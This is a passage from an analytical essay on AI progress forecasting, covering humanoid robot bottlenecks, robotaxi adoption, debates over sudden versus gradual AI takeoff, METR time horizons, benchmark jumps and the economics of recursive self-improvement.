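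Magnets are a more immediate problem. Musk has complained about limited supplies of rare-earth magnets from China, and Goldman Sachs analysts also list dependence on Chinese rare earths as a constraint, according to Parkiet. But Chinese companies already make nearly all the world's humanoids, so a shortage outside China would mostly affect where factories make robots rather than how many. Epoch AI estimates that current production of servo motors could supply about 4.5 million humanoids a year, so reducers would run short long before motors.

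Running the robots would take less electricity than one might expect. At Todd's figure of 0.3 kilowatts for Optimus, 100 million robots working around the clock would need 30 gigawatts, the output of about 30 large nuclear reactors. Making the robots and running their AI would take additional electricity.

Governments could also ban robots. Binder thinks bans could delay the growth of a robot economy but not stop it, because a country that banned robots would fall behind those that allowed them. This argument is stronger for factories than for care homes. Factories can move abroad but care homes can't, and keeping unsupervised robots away from frail people sacrifices far less industrial power than banning them from making steel. Robots may therefore multiply in factories for years before many people encounter one at home or in hospital.

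### How robotaxis spread

Robotaxis are the closest precedent for machines that leave the laboratory and do a paid job in public. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. By 2025, Brooks counted five major cities with the service, so the number had doubled about every two years. Waymo's target of ten in 2026 would require faster growth. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* includes the argument that Waymo's technology basically works, but most taxis won't be driverless for years because companies have to build factories and get approval from regulators.

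Tesla may show that a later entrant can grow faster. It reported in October 2026 that its robotaxis had driven nearly 2 million miles without supervision, after an eightfold increase in one quarter. But the starting figure was small, and most of that driving could have taken place in a single city.

General-purpose robots would have some advantages over robotaxis. A warehouse owner can put a robot to work without permission to use city streets, and a robot's mistakes there, such as dropping a box, are less likely to kill someone. On the other hand, Waymo could buy finished cars from an industry that makes 90 million a year, while robot makers are still building their supply chain. If a general-purpose robot first worked without supervision in 2030 and then spread at Waymo's early pace, it would be in only a handful of cities in 2035.

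## What a sudden arrival means, and whether progress so far has been sudden

A sudden arrival is more plausible for AGI than for robots, because companies can copy a finished AI model far faster than factories can build robots. But "sudden" can mean at least three things: a break from the earlier trend, a short transition from human-level AI to something far beyond it, or an event that catches observers unprepared. AI progress up to December 2026 has been very fast and has surprised most forecasters. Some of the speed-ups are real, but most of the apparent breaks from the trend look much smaller when progress is measured differently or compared with a better baseline.

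### Breaks, short transitions and surprises

AI Impacts measures sudden jumps most clearly, by counting how many years of progress at the previous rate happened in a single step. It calls a step of at least ten years a discontinuity. In a 2020 review of nearly 40 technological trends, it found ten events that were each equal to more than a century of earlier progress. The first nuclear weapons were equal to about 7,000 years of earlier progress in explosive energy per kilogram, but it found no clear jump in explosive energy per dollar, because the first bombs were extremely expensive. AI Impacts chose many of the trends because it suspected a jump, so its results exaggerate how common jumps are.

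As the bomb example shows, whether progress looks sudden depends on how it is measured, and AI has no agreed measure. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a scale of AI ability with equal steps, like degrees Celsius. A rise from 40% to 50% on a test might reflect a tiny improvement or an enormous one. Test scores can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, so on their own they can't support claims about a "big leap".

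The length of the transition is a separate matter, and researchers define a "slow" one differently. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The world economy now grows about 3% a year, so it takes more than 20 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, so Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be the fastest global economic growth in history. Bostrom's definition would probably class it as moderate, so two people who disagree about whether takeoff will be "slow" may expect the same events.

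Neither definition is much use for judging progress so far. Bostrom's measures time from roughly human-level AI onward, and Christiano's depends on growth that hasn't begun. Past progress can show whether AI tends to improve in jumps, but that is only indirect evidence about whether the last steps to AGI will be sudden.

Surprise depends on the observer as well as the technology. Steady exponential growth can be both fast and surprising without any break in the trend. Suppose the longest job an AI can do starts at one hour and doubles every four months. After three years it is 512 hours, about three months of full-time work. A firm whose projects all take about 400 hours would see the AI fail for almost three years and then succeed within a few months. AI would seem to that firm to have arrived suddenly, even though anyone who had plotted the doublings could have predicted the date.

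### From apes to humans, and the missing insight

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has made the best-known case for a sudden jump in AI ability. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor roughly six or seven million years ago, a short time in evolution. A human brain is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts. Yet humans have built rockets and gone to the Moon, while chimpanzees can't build even crude rockets. Yudkowsky concludes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that modest changes to a brain can produce enormous gains in ability. If the same holds for AI, a slightly better design could take it from unimpressive to far more capable than people.

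The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, attributes most of the difference to culture. People with modern brains lived as foragers for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, and they eventually became powerful through the knowledge they accumulated, shared and passed on. Hanson also thinks that intelligence consists of many separate tools and that progress usually comes from many small innovations, which rivals copy or buy. He therefore doubts that one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. But he does think economic growth could speed up abruptly. He has estimated from the earlier shifts to farming and industry that the next such shift could make the economy double in weeks or months.

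Christiano replies that evolution had hardly selected for the ability to do science, because chimpanzees didn't survive by doing it. Large gains were therefore available as soon as that ability became useful. AI companies, by contrast, are constantly trying to make their systems useful, so they should pick up the easy gains early, and a mediocre version of each ability should appear before an excellent one.

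Yudkowsky's side answers both by arguing that culture can't explain the whole difference between humans and chimpanzees. A chimpanzee brought up among people doesn't learn calculus, so some change in the brain must have made culture possible. This is a good answer to Hanson about apes, but it applies poorly to AI, because language models already learn from almost everything people have written and so have crossed any threshold there was for using human culture.

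The counter-reply to Christiano is stronger. Companies do want useful systems, but the first and largest stage of training rewards a model only for predicting text. Its other abilities are largely by-products, just as the human ability to do science was a by-product of evolution. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which stage. Christiano's argument applies better to the later stages of training, in which companies deliberately reward good programs and correct proofs.

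A break could also come from a single missing insight, such as the brain-like learning algorithm that Steven Byrnes expects. There are a few precedents in technology. One of AI Impacts' ten large discontinuities was a ceramic, announced in 1987, that conducts electricity without resistance at a much higher temperature than any material known before. But most inventions worked badly at first, and the largest changes in AI since 2020 also had weaker forerunners. For example, models could write out their reasoning step by step before companies trained them to do it well.

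Yudkowsky and Christiano found one concrete prediction they disagreed on. In 2021 and 2022, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. On its own, this result is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view, doubling its odds relative to Christiano's. Both men had thought the outcome unlikely, and the prediction tested whether progress would be faster than expected, not whether it would come in one jump.

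### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have also looked for small jumps in the progress of language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Their examples included arithmetic such as three-digit addition, on which versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across a wide range of sizes before accuracy rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters.

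Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo disputed this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that the jumps came from the scoring. On a widely used collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one of which gave no credit unless the whole answer was exactly right. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, performance on arithmetic improved smoothly. They also produced apparent emergence in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

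This happens in a 20-step task, for example, because errors compound, as they do in a robot's long jobs. The table assumes that the model can't correct its mistakes.

| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 85% | 4% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

As accuracy per step rises from 80% to 95%, success on a 20-step task rises from 1% to 36%. An ability can therefore seem to appear from almost nothing when only finished answers are scored, even though counting correct steps would show steady improvement.

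This makes the jump predictable in principle, but the jump is still real for anyone who needs the finished product. A proof with one false step is invalid, and a company can't file a tax return that is 95% complete. So although Schaeffer and colleagues showed that many apparent breaks have smooth causes, they didn't show that useful abilities arrive smoothly.

Later work suggests that scoring doesn't fully explain sudden improvements. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tests, models did no better than random guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain level, and then began to improve. This held even under scoring rules that gave partial credit.

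OpenAI's experience in 2026 fits that pattern. Its staff had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year. OpenAI reports that after they switched to a model with a prediction error of about 0.76 (GPT-4's was about 0.91), answers to questions some of them had thought about for years arrived one after another in a single message thread. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi accepts the account but doubts that the lower error explains it, since nearly everything about the models was improving at once. He also quotes Yudkowsky, who said that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Researchers can therefore forecast the error fairly well without knowing what a model with that error can do.

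### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has produced the most widely quoted measure of progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do software tasks and times them, runs an AI agent six times on each task, and fits a curve to the results:

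chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%.

The two hours in a two-hour time horizon are how long the tasks take a person, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. The horizon describes the AI's success across tasks of about that length, not how much of each task it can do. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

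The early trend was smooth, with the horizon on METR's original tasks doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time was about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in less than two years.

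Under AI Impacts' definition, this is a change of pace and not a discontinuity, since a year at the new rate brings about as much progress as two at the old one. It is still clearly fast, and it surprised even specialists. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published forecasts for 2026 in mid-January. About a month later, she wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that her software engineering forecasts already felt "much too conservative".

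The exact rate is less certain than it looks. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models were the same. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours had a margin of error from 5 hours to 66, and that some of the apparent speed-up might be a statistical artefact. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the timings for relying on a small, unrepresentative group of people. These faults could change the estimated doubling time by weeks or perhaps months, but they can't plausibly explain a rise in the time horizon from the 30 seconds that Lee gives for GPT-3.5 to more than a day.

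A more serious problem is that METR's results may not apply to other kinds of work. Its tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best on such tasks. The November update also included work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR and that METR's staff judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A horizon of 27 hours therefore describes one kind of work, and METR expects horizons for different kinds of work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

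### Did reasoning models break the trend?

The best candidate for a sudden change in publicly known AI progress came in 2024, with models trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results on four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, which used unusual machine learning problems and allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

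So this was a jump as well as a change of pace, at least in mathematics and programming. It is less clear whether progress has sped up again since. In a recent entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's models roughly doubled their pace of improvement in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. If the most advanced models had doubled their pace twice, they would now be improving four times as fast as they originally were, but they aren't. Anthropic may simply have adopted the same training method later.

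thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, answers that the public record is incomplete. Anthropic's released models could fit a single step up, at Claude Mythos, followed by the old pace. When METR added models that the company had not released, the pace itself had increased. This favours a lasting acceleration at Anthropic, but it doesn't refute nostalgebraist, because a late switch to large-scale reasoning training could also produce a lasting one. The two explanations have different implications for the future, since a company can adopt a training method only once, whereas AI that helps with research could keep raising the pace.

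### How one release can be both a leap and a small step

The sharpest recent jump was on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. People can solve every game, but the leading models scored under 1% when the benchmark came out. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which runs the test. ARC Prize called the result a step change, though it doesn't regard Astra as AGI.

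Progress since March has been remarkably quick, but the comparison exaggerates what one release contributed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 7.8% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Astra therefore about doubled the best score, to two-thirds, and earlier models had already made a good part of the total gain in the six months before its release.

The software around the model also affects its score. The standard setup lets Astra keep only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9% with a second setup that preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. On a low reasoning setting, the same change raised its score from 17.5% to 98.0%, which would look like a historic breakthrough if it happened between two models.

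The games themselves make abrupt results more likely. In the second setup, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected before the launch that AI would need many more moves than people even when it won. ARC Prize observes that once a model has worked out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. A small improvement in working out the rules can therefore turn a complete failure into an efficient win.

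Other tests in OpenAI's announcement show how uneven Astra's improvement was.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| ExploitBench, June to August 2026 (turning recent software flaws into attacks) | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
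| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| LifeSciBench (biology) | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (points, a combination of many tests) | 60.9 | 61.2 |

September's progress looks negligible on the combined index but large in computer security and scientific computing. Astra's lead also depends on which rival it is compared with. On Terminal-Bench Science, the lead shrinks from 42 points to 12 when the rival is Claude Fable 5.1, which had already scored 52.6%. Claude Fable 5.1 also scored higher than Astra on the combined index, at 65.7.

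Robot control shows the same effect. Astra had an enormous lead over other language models on the RoboDojo tasks, where Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Flash failed almost as often as GPT-5.5. But Astra beat the best specialised robot policy by only three points. The jump is good evidence that language models have gained a new ability, but not that robots in general suddenly improved.

### The fall in pretraining loss

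In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct fragment of text, averaged over the whole text. OpenAI measures it on a part of its own code that its models haven't seen. GPT-3.5 had a loss of 0.99, and the model that produced the mathematics results had a loss of 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the two models typically gave the correct fragment probabilities of about 37% and 47%, respectively.

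*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the 13 models that OpenAI published. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. By November, the new rate had produced more than five years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. This is the sharpest change in trend in any of the recent data, but it was spread over several models, so no single step amounted to the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires.

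AI that speeds up AI research is one possible cause, but OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, with automation playing a smaller part. More specifically, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, so when it solved its problems, the gains from two years of ordinary research and unused compute arrived together. If so, loss had been falling unusually slowly before the change. Averaged over the whole period from GPT-3.5 to late 2026, loss fell by about 0.06 a year. The latest rate is less than three times that average, compared with seven times the earlier rate.

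The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve may result from how it was measured. thezvi thinks this unlikely but notes that OpenAI's sample of unseen code is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into fragments, and it is unclear whether the curve is corrected for this. But that change came nearly two years before the bend, so it can't easily explain the bend.

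Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) explains that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from an index that combines many tests of ability.

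| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Reasoning models raised ability by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while loss hardly moved. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but was less capable. Loss falling seven times as fast therefore doesn't mean that overall ability is improving seven times as fast. It does mean that both main stages of training are now improving quickly, which was not true in 2024 or 2025.

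### Does adoption set the pace?

An AI system can gain an ability long before many people use it, and many people can use it before it changes the economy. Sarma and colleagues call these stages capability, deployment and transformation, and each can be sudden or gradual. Robotaxis, for example, have been able to drive themselves for years but are still rare.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a general argument on this gap in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and spreading those products through society, and they think the last stage sets the pace of AI's effects. Their main precedent is electric power. Early factory owners replaced a steam engine with a big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after companies had rebuilt factories around many small motors, reorganised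 the work and trained people differently. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the same course, especially in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm and regulators want evidence. They also warn that high usage figures can mislead. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it was involved in at most 3.5% of working hours.

Critics reply that a sufficiently capable AI could help a company reorganise, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. Software also needs no new wiring, and doctors and lawyers began using chatbots without waiting for their institutions. If an AI could do everything a remote employee does, an employer could hire it much as it hires a person and work with it through email, documents and meetings, without having to rebuild anything.

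The Remote Labor Index tests something close to that last case. It uses 240 real projects that clients had given to freelancers and checks whether an AI's work meets the standard the client had accepted. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best AI agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 managed 41.25%, up from 21.25% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to El País' *Cómo evaluar una IA para delegar tareas en empresas de software*. A client who can send a job to a freelancer can send it to an AI just as easily, so slow reorganisation does little to protect this sort of work. But each project in the index starts with the client's complete original instructions and files, and in many jobs, finding out what the client wants is a large part of the work.

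Evidence from inside companies is more favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents complete 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. By that measure the 50% horizon is around two hours, compared with METR's 27. The writer Ramez Naam calculates that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and says in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is growing. His comparison is a strong argument against treating a 27-hour horizon as 27 hours of ordinary work, but it doesn't show that progress on ordinary work is slow. OpenAI's agents completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March, and by October they did better than that on tasks twice as long.

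Lack of trust also slows adoption. When Claude Mythos Preview completed some tasks that take a person about 16 hours, the newsletter fasterplease argued in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* that a new record wouldn't by itself persuade American companies to hand work over to AI. The use of AI at work has outpaced most forecasts, but GDP and employment have barely changed, so the wider figures fit both sudden and gradual change.

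Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about hospitals, courts and most large employers, where a sudden gain in AI's abilities would take years to have its full effect. Their argument is much weaker for the companies that build AI. These companies can use a new model months before its release, need no regulator's permission, and employ people who are keen to try it. The median researcher at OpenAI used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September. A sudden advance could therefore happen inside a few laboratories while the rest of the economy looked almost unchanged.

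## Whether AI will speed up its own development

AI companies already use AI to improve AI. In 2025, a Google DeepMind system called AlphaEvolve found changes that cut a language model's training time by 1%, according to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025). A 1% saving matters little by itself, but if such savings add up to a software feedback loop, years of progress might happen in months.

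### Good's argument and its missing premise

I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in 1965. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion", a passage that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues quote in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

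1. People will build a machine that surpasses everyone at all intellectual work.
2. Designing machines is intellectual work, so this machine can design a better one.
3. The better machine can design a still better one, and so on.
4. Each improvement makes the next one easier by more than it gets harder.

The word "unquestionably" depends on the fourth premise, which the quoted passage leaves out. The first three premises guarantee only a series of improvements, each of which could take longer than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even full automation of AI research need not cause an explosion if ideas become harder to find or if research runs short of something AI can't supply.

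Ideas in AI become harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of deleting duplicated text from training data, an easy gain that can be made only once.

### When progress accelerates

Economists describe this with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 for research in general. Applied to AI, it has one main equation:

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)

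A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning the useful work it does per chip operation. R is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much adding research effort speeds up progress. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work; at λ = 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to double the pace. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, doubling the software's efficiency halves its percentage rate of improvement for the same effort.

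With human researchers, R rises only when companies hire. But if AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, then doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. R then rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates if r = λ/β is above 1. The table assumes that β = 1 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes four months.

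| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 87% as long | 5 weeks | 23 months |
| 1.0 | The same | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 14 months | 81 months |

At r = 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that in theory infinitely many fit into 31 months, though real software would hit physical limits first. The acceleration would probably also be gentler, because r = 1.2 with β = 1 requires a λ above 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is the same but each doubling takes 93% as long as the last.

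An r below 1 doesn't rule out a burst of progress either. If r is 0.8, β is 1, and AI multiplies research effort by ten on the day it takes over the research, progress immediately becomes 6.3 times as fast. It then slows, and returns to its old pace only when the software is 10,000 times as efficient. That would count as sudden by most definitions, even though Good's fourth premise would be false.

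### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the past growth of software efficiency by the past growth of research effort. If efficiency doubled twice while effort doubled once, r is 2. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson at Forethought, a research institute, collected such figures for several kinds of software and estimated that r was between 1 and 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later estimated it at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

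Davidson and Houlden also estimated how large a takeoff would be by combining r with guesses about how much AI would speed up research when it first took over the work and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They put the chance that the loop would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year at about 60%, and the chance that it would produce more than ten at about 20%. These are informed guesses, because nobody has observed the initial speed-up or the limits of software.

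Tadepalli compares their figures with estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and his own.

| Estimate of r | Data | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Several kinds of software | – | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
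| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the ranges include 1, so the data don't show whether progress would accelerate. The estimate for language models is the most relevant and the highest, but all these estimates may be too high. While AI companies were hiring researchers, they were also buying far more chips. If some of the progress came from the chips, a calculation that counts only researchers overstates their contribution.

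Tadepalli also objects to the standard model itself. It assumes that numbers can make up for lack of skill, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of that work each chip can do. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. Without gains in capability, research ends up waiting for people to do the remaining tasks, and without gains in efficiency, the same chips have to cover more tasks with less computing power for each.

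He estimates capability from METR's time horizons. Given his figures for how long research tasks take, each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Capability is therefore probably improving fast enough for an explosion, but efficiency is very close to the threshold. When he drew the uncertain numbers at random 200,000 times, both improved fast enough in 49% of draws. Efficiency alone was too slow in 37%, capability alone in 7%, and both in 7%. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of draws where efficiency improved most slowly, but occurred in 85% of the fifth where it improved fastest.

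Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. He used historical data and left out the chips that researchers need for experiments. A shortage of chips would make an explosion less likely than in his simulation. The time horizon has recently grown faster than he assumed, but this hardly changes his result, because capability wasn't the main limit.

Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much each improvement in AI would have to help researchers for progress to become self-sustaining. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, and put the threshold at a 15% gain in research productivity for each extra point. One point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Anthropic staff estimate that over about the same period, the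 speed-up engineers got from AI went from roughly nothing to fourfold, which works out at 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop isn't self-sustaining yet, though it seems to be getting stronger.

That conclusion is uncertain because both the 9% figure and the threshold could be wrong. A fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, which would put the true figure below 9%. But an average over 16 points doesn't show any recent rise, and if the whole gain came from the last eight points, each was worth 19%. The threshold is based on algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, but one of the estimates the paper cites is tenfold. If only that number changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate, and the loop would already be self-sustaining.

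### Whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop

AI researchers can have ideas very quickly, but somebody has to test the ideas, and testing usually means training models. If the number of chips stays fixed, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. How much this matters depends on how well researchers can substitute for chips. A standard production function with equal weights describes the possibilities:

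research effort = (½ × chips^ρ + ½ × researchers^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) measures how easily chips and researchers can replace each other. When it is negative, the scarcer input limits research effort. If both start at one unit and only the number of researchers grows without end, the term for researchers shrinks towards zero and research effort approaches (½)^(1/ρ), which is 2 at ρ = −1 and 32 at ρ = −0.2. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes the square root of chips times researchers, which has no ceiling.

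| Increase in researchers, same chips | Research effort at ρ = −1 | At ρ = −0.2 | At ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100-fold | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0 | 10 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | Unlimited |

So a bottleneck can prevent an explosion and still allow a great deal of progress. At ρ = −1, unlimited AI researchers would increase research no more than doubling both the staff and the chips would. At ρ = −0.2, they could eventually do decades of research in a year, if all the extra effort turned into progress.

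Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily chips can replace researchers, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, so companies should have shifted strongly towards chips if replacing researchers was easy. Whitfill and Wu measured the shift by the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). If it is above 1, chips and researchers replace each other easily enough for an explosion to be possible. If it is below 1, chips become a bottleneck, and an explosion would require progress to accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers, which they consider implausible.

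They got opposite answers depending on how they measured compute. When they counted raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58, which means chips and researchers were good substitutes. They then counted the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest model, which have become more expensive as models have grown. By that measure the elasticity was about zero, which means extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

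Neither result is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations from the four companies, and no direct data on research compute. They assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training its models. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes both of them, call the findings inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

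People who expect an explosion have several replies to the bottleneck argument. One is that better researchers need fewer experiments because they choose them more carefully, and that they can learn from small ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, the compute for one large experiment is enough for a thousand small ones. Human researchers already do this, though, so it only eases the bottleneck if AI becomes better at it than they are.

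Another reply is that more efficient algorithms reduce the computing power every experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu answer that the same algorithms improve the largest models just as much, so a company that keeps training the largest model it can will still be able to run only the same number of nearly full-size tests. This is correct, but a company could stop enlarging its models for a while and use the computing power it saves for experiments.

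Some evidence also suggests that good algorithms depend on large computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Hans Gundlach and others in which algorithms for the largest models became 2.5 times as efficient each year, compared with 1.5 times for small ones. If this gap is due to the nature of algorithms, progress would soon slow without more chips. But the gap may instead be due to companies expecting more chips every year and looking for methods that would suit them. If they expected no new chips, they would have a reason to look for other methods. Past data can't distinguish between these explanations.

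In practice the number of chips won't be fixed. Better models earn more money, which buys more chips, and this slower loop is already running. Political opposition can weaken it. Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled because of local resistance in the first three months of 2026.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether recursive self-improvement (RSI) has started comes from inside Anthropic. The company has defined a threshold at which it would tighten its security and monitoring, namely AI that speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said it didn't believe its models had reached this point and invited METR to check. METR spent 11 weeks studying unpublished test scores, training data and compute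 use, and interviewed staff.

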